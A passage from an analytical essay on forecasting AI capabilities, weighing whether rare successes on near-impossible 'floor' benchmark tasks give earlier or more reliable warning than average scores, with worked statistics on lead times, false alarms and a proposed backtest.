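A task with a low success rate can still be informative if its slope is steep. A task with a slope of 5 and a 1% success rate is about as informative as one with a slope of 1 and a 50% success rate, because information increases with the square of the slope. But a steeper slope also means that a smaller rise in ability takes the task off the floor. The steeper task goes from 1% to 50% as ability rises by 0.9 units, compared with 4.6 units for the other.

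### Abilities that an average dilutes

The calculation assumes that every task measures the same ability. Defenders of floor tasks can reply that they care about specific abilities, which barely affect an average score.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, four of which require a skill that no existing model has. A new model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt at those four and does no better than earlier models on the rest. Its expected average score is 0.2 percentage points higher. With ten attempts at each task, the average can have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the increase would go unnoticed. But the model has a 98.5% chance of succeeding at least once in its 40 attempts at the four tasks, where earlier models never succeeded.

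This is a good argument for watching floor tasks that represent a particular danger, such as breaking into a protected network. It is weaker for a mixed set of floor tasks. The four tasks in the example stand out because the tester knew beforehand that they belonged together. A tester who looked through all 200 afterwards could find four that had improved by luck.

Measuring several abilities separately is another way to deal with dilution. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* that rates each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention and reasoning it demands and how unfamiliar it is. A model's results on many rated tasks produce a profile of its strengths, which can predict whether it will succeed on a task it has never attempted.

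A profile could help a tester find what keeps a task at the floor. If a model meets every demand except the one for reasoning, its progress on other reasoning tasks is the trend to watch. However, the method only predicts how an existing model will do on a new task. To predict when a future model will succeed, a forecaster must still estimate how fast each ability will grow.

### Tasks between 1% and 10%

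Tasks with success rates between 1% and 10% are a useful compromise because they are hard enough to reveal a specific weakness, but successes are common enough to show a trend. In a logistic model with a slope of 1, a 1.14-logit rise in ability would raise a 1% success rate to about 3% and a 10% success rate to about 26%.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Expected successes in 300 attempts, before and after |
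|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3 and 0.9 |
| 2% | 6% | 6 and 18 |
| 50% | 76% | 150 and 227 |

The tester would probably miss the change on the first task but not on the second.

The tester should choose tasks using one batch of attempts and measure them with another, because chance successes can affect which tasks are chosen. Suppose that 200 tasks each have a true success rate of 0.5% and the tester tries each one 20 times. About 18 of them will produce exactly one success and appear to have a 5% success rate. Most of these will have no successes on the next test, which could look like a decline.

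The tester also has to keep replacing floor tasks. Performance on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 4.7 logits in three months this summer. At that pace, the success rate on a task with a slope of 1 rises from 1% to 10% in under seven weeks.

### Whether progress on a task continues

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, tested whether performance on a task keeps improving once it has just begun to improve, using language models from Google and DeepMind. For each task, the author compared the gain from a small model to a medium one with the gain from the medium model to a large one. Across several sets of tasks, the correlation was close to zero. For PaLM, the gain between 8 and 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the gain between 62 and 540 billion.

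Several readers blamed noise, because many of the tasks had only about 100 questions. The author replied that pure noise would make the correlation negative. If the medium model happens to score too high on a task, its gain over the small model looks too large and the large model's gain over it looks too small.

Both sides have a point, as a simple model shows. Suppose each task has its own true gain, the same at both steps, with variance τ² across tasks. If each measured score also has random error with variance σ², the correlation between the two gains is

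(τ² − σ²)/(τ² + 2σ²)

The correlation is −0.5 if there are no real differences between tasks, zero if the spread in true gains across tasks (τ) equals the sampling error in a score (σ), and +0.5 if τ is twice σ. On a task with 100 questions and a score near 50%, σ is about five points, so true gains that also varied by about five points from task to task would produce a correlation of zero. The author thought it unlikely that noise and real differences would cancel in every comparison. But the comparisons covered only a few models, and one critic pointed out that testing one pair of models on many tasks isn't the same as testing many pairs.

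Other readers suggested that scores on each task follow an S-curve, rising quickly at an unpredictable model size. DeepMind's medium model had 7 billion parameters and its large one had 280 billion. Scores on a task could stay flat below 7 billion, then rise and level off before 280 billion, so the first gain would not help predict the second. Gains would continue only on tasks where the medium model was halfway up the curve. Converting scores to logits left the correlation near zero, so the compression of percentages near 0% and 100% does not explain the lack of correlation.

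The post is weak evidence about modern models, but it is a reason not to predict a single task's future gains from its last one. Such predictions are even less useful for tasks still at the floor, because their past gains are all about zero and can't be used to rank them.

### What moved first

The second premise is that scores on floor tasks rise before wider gains appear. A few recent cases allow a rough check. Epoch's index began rising faster in mid-to-late 2024, and the best-known jump from the floor in that period, o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, came in December. In that case, the floor-task score rose at about the same time as the average or slightly later.

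In 2026, OpenAI's researchers could have seen the change in their pretraining loss before performance on either floor task improved, but outsiders could see the floor tasks improve first. Cotra and Denain date the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February. AISI saw a model complete one of its simulated networks for the first time in April, and the record on ARC-AGI-3 first rose in June. OpenAI did not publish the losses of its 13 models until November, five to seven months after those improvements.

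These cases are too few to establish a rule, and they come from tasks that people remember because scores on them rose. A fair test would also count floor tasks where scores rose without any wider gain, and those where scores stayed at chance while models improved on other tasks.

The 2026 record shows, at most, that floor tasks can be the earliest public sign of progress when developers keep better measures to themselves. Developers need floor tasks less for tracking general ability, though they may still need them for tracking specific dangers.

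### Warnings and release dates

A warning can affect a decision about the next model only if it comes before that model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to Cotra. On the ARC-AGI leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared about 8 weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared 11 weeks after that. A useful warning therefore has to come at least two to two and a half months ahead, and earlier if a company needs time to build new safeguards.

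A floor task and an average score together give a rough estimate of how long a model will take to succeed at the task. The floor task limits how close the model can be to success, and the average shows how fast it is approaching. The table shows how long a model would take to reach 50% from the highest success rate consistent with a run of failures, assuming a slope of 1 and the recent pace on ARC-AGI-3.

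| Failures with no success | Highest plausible success rate | Shortest time to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 3% | 2.2 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.7 months |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.2 months |

At this pace, ten failures are too few to be confident that a task will stay out of reach until the next release, and a hundred are barely enough. Each further tenfold increase in testing extends that confidence by only about a month and a half. If the slope is 3 instead of 1, these periods are a third as long, and even 10,000 failures justify confidence for less than two months.

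Early successes give a similarly short warning. At the same pace, a task's success rate takes about six and a half weeks to rise from 1% to 10%. If a company releases a model every two and a half months, there is about a 60% chance that one of its releases falls in that range. At most one would, because a task at 1% in one release would be at about 34% in the next, and a task at 10% would be at about 85%. OpenAI's published results on Zero Energy went from no successes to no failures, with no result between 1% and 10%.

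If loss fell as fast as it recently has for OpenAI's models, the four lead times from fine-tuning would shrink to between one and three months. Only two of the four warnings would come before the next release, and only days before it.

Developers can get more warning than these figures suggest, because they can test a model repeatedly during training. They may also be able to set limits in advance. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Since pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, a floor task tested during reinforcement learning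 could be a useful supplement, provided the tester runs enough attempts.

### The cost of false alarms

Floor tasks are unusually prone to false alarms because a single apparent success can trigger one. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 floor tasks, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000. Even if the model can't do any of the tasks, it has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed at least once. One such mistake would raise the average score over those 1,000 attempts by only 0.1 percentage points.

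Requiring two successes on the same task reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 0.5%, if the checker's errors are random. It does not help with faulty tests, leaked solutions or changes in tools, so the tester still has to check for those.

A real success on a floor task can be a false alarm too, if no wider gain follows. This matters more when such gains are rare. Suppose one release in ten brings a large gain, and alarms go off before 80% of these releases and 20% of the others. In 100 releases there would be eight correct alarms and 18 false ones, so an alarm would be right only 31% of the time.

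Whether 31% is good enough depends on the response. If acting on an alarm costs C and acting on a correct one prevents a loss of B, acting pays when

0.31 × B > C

so the loss prevented has to be at least 3.25 times the cost. This is easy to satisfy if the response is another week of testing. It is much harder if the response is to delay a product for months, unless the possible harm is very large. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for alarms that lead to closer examination, and doubtful for alarms that automatically stop a release.

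### A direct test

None of the studies described here compared how well floor tasks and average scores forecast the same event. Researchers could do this with a backtest, in which they make forecasts from old results and check them against later results. They could split the results by time as Zhang and colleagues did, who fitted their curves to one period and tested them on the next.

| Part of the test | Specification |
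|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 unpublished tasks with written answers, 30 in each of ten fields. In each field, 20 supply the signals and 10 define the event |
| Models | 20 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) in order of release, all with the same tools and budget |
| Event | The average score on a field's ten reserved tasks rises by at least 20 points from one model to the next |
| Floor alarm | At least two of the field's floor tasks produce a success in 100 attempts, and again in 100 new attempts |
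| Average alarm | The field's average score rises faster than its earlier trend by a set margin |
| Lead time | Days and releases between the alarm and the event |
| False alarm | No event within two releases of the alarm |

Researchers have to measure the event on reserved tasks, because if the same tasks supplied both the signal and the event, a floor alarm could be the start of the event rather than a forecast of it. They should also choose the floor tasks for each date using only the results available by then, and set the alarm thresholds on the first ten models before testing those thresholds on the rest.

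Both alarms should use the same number of attempts and have the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise a more sensitive alarm would seem better just because it went off more often. A third forecast should combine the two signals. If it does no better than the average alone, the floor tasks have added nothing. Researchers could repeat the comparison with tasks on which systems score 1% to 10%.

The whole test would take about 1.2 million attempts, or $12,000 at one cent each. Long agent tasks would cost far more. A bigger problem is the small number of models. Ten test models and ten fields give 100 cases, of which perhaps 80 would have no event. If the floor alarm never went off in those 80, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4%. But a strong new model may improve in every field at once, so the 80 cases might be equivalent to only eight independent ones, and the rate could then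 be as high as 31%.

Researchers could reduce the risk of hindsight bias by also testing the method on future models. They would publish today's floor tasks, the alarm rules and their forecasts, then run the tasks on each new model, apply the rules and check the forecasts. A company that releases a model every two to two and a half months would provide only five or six results a year.
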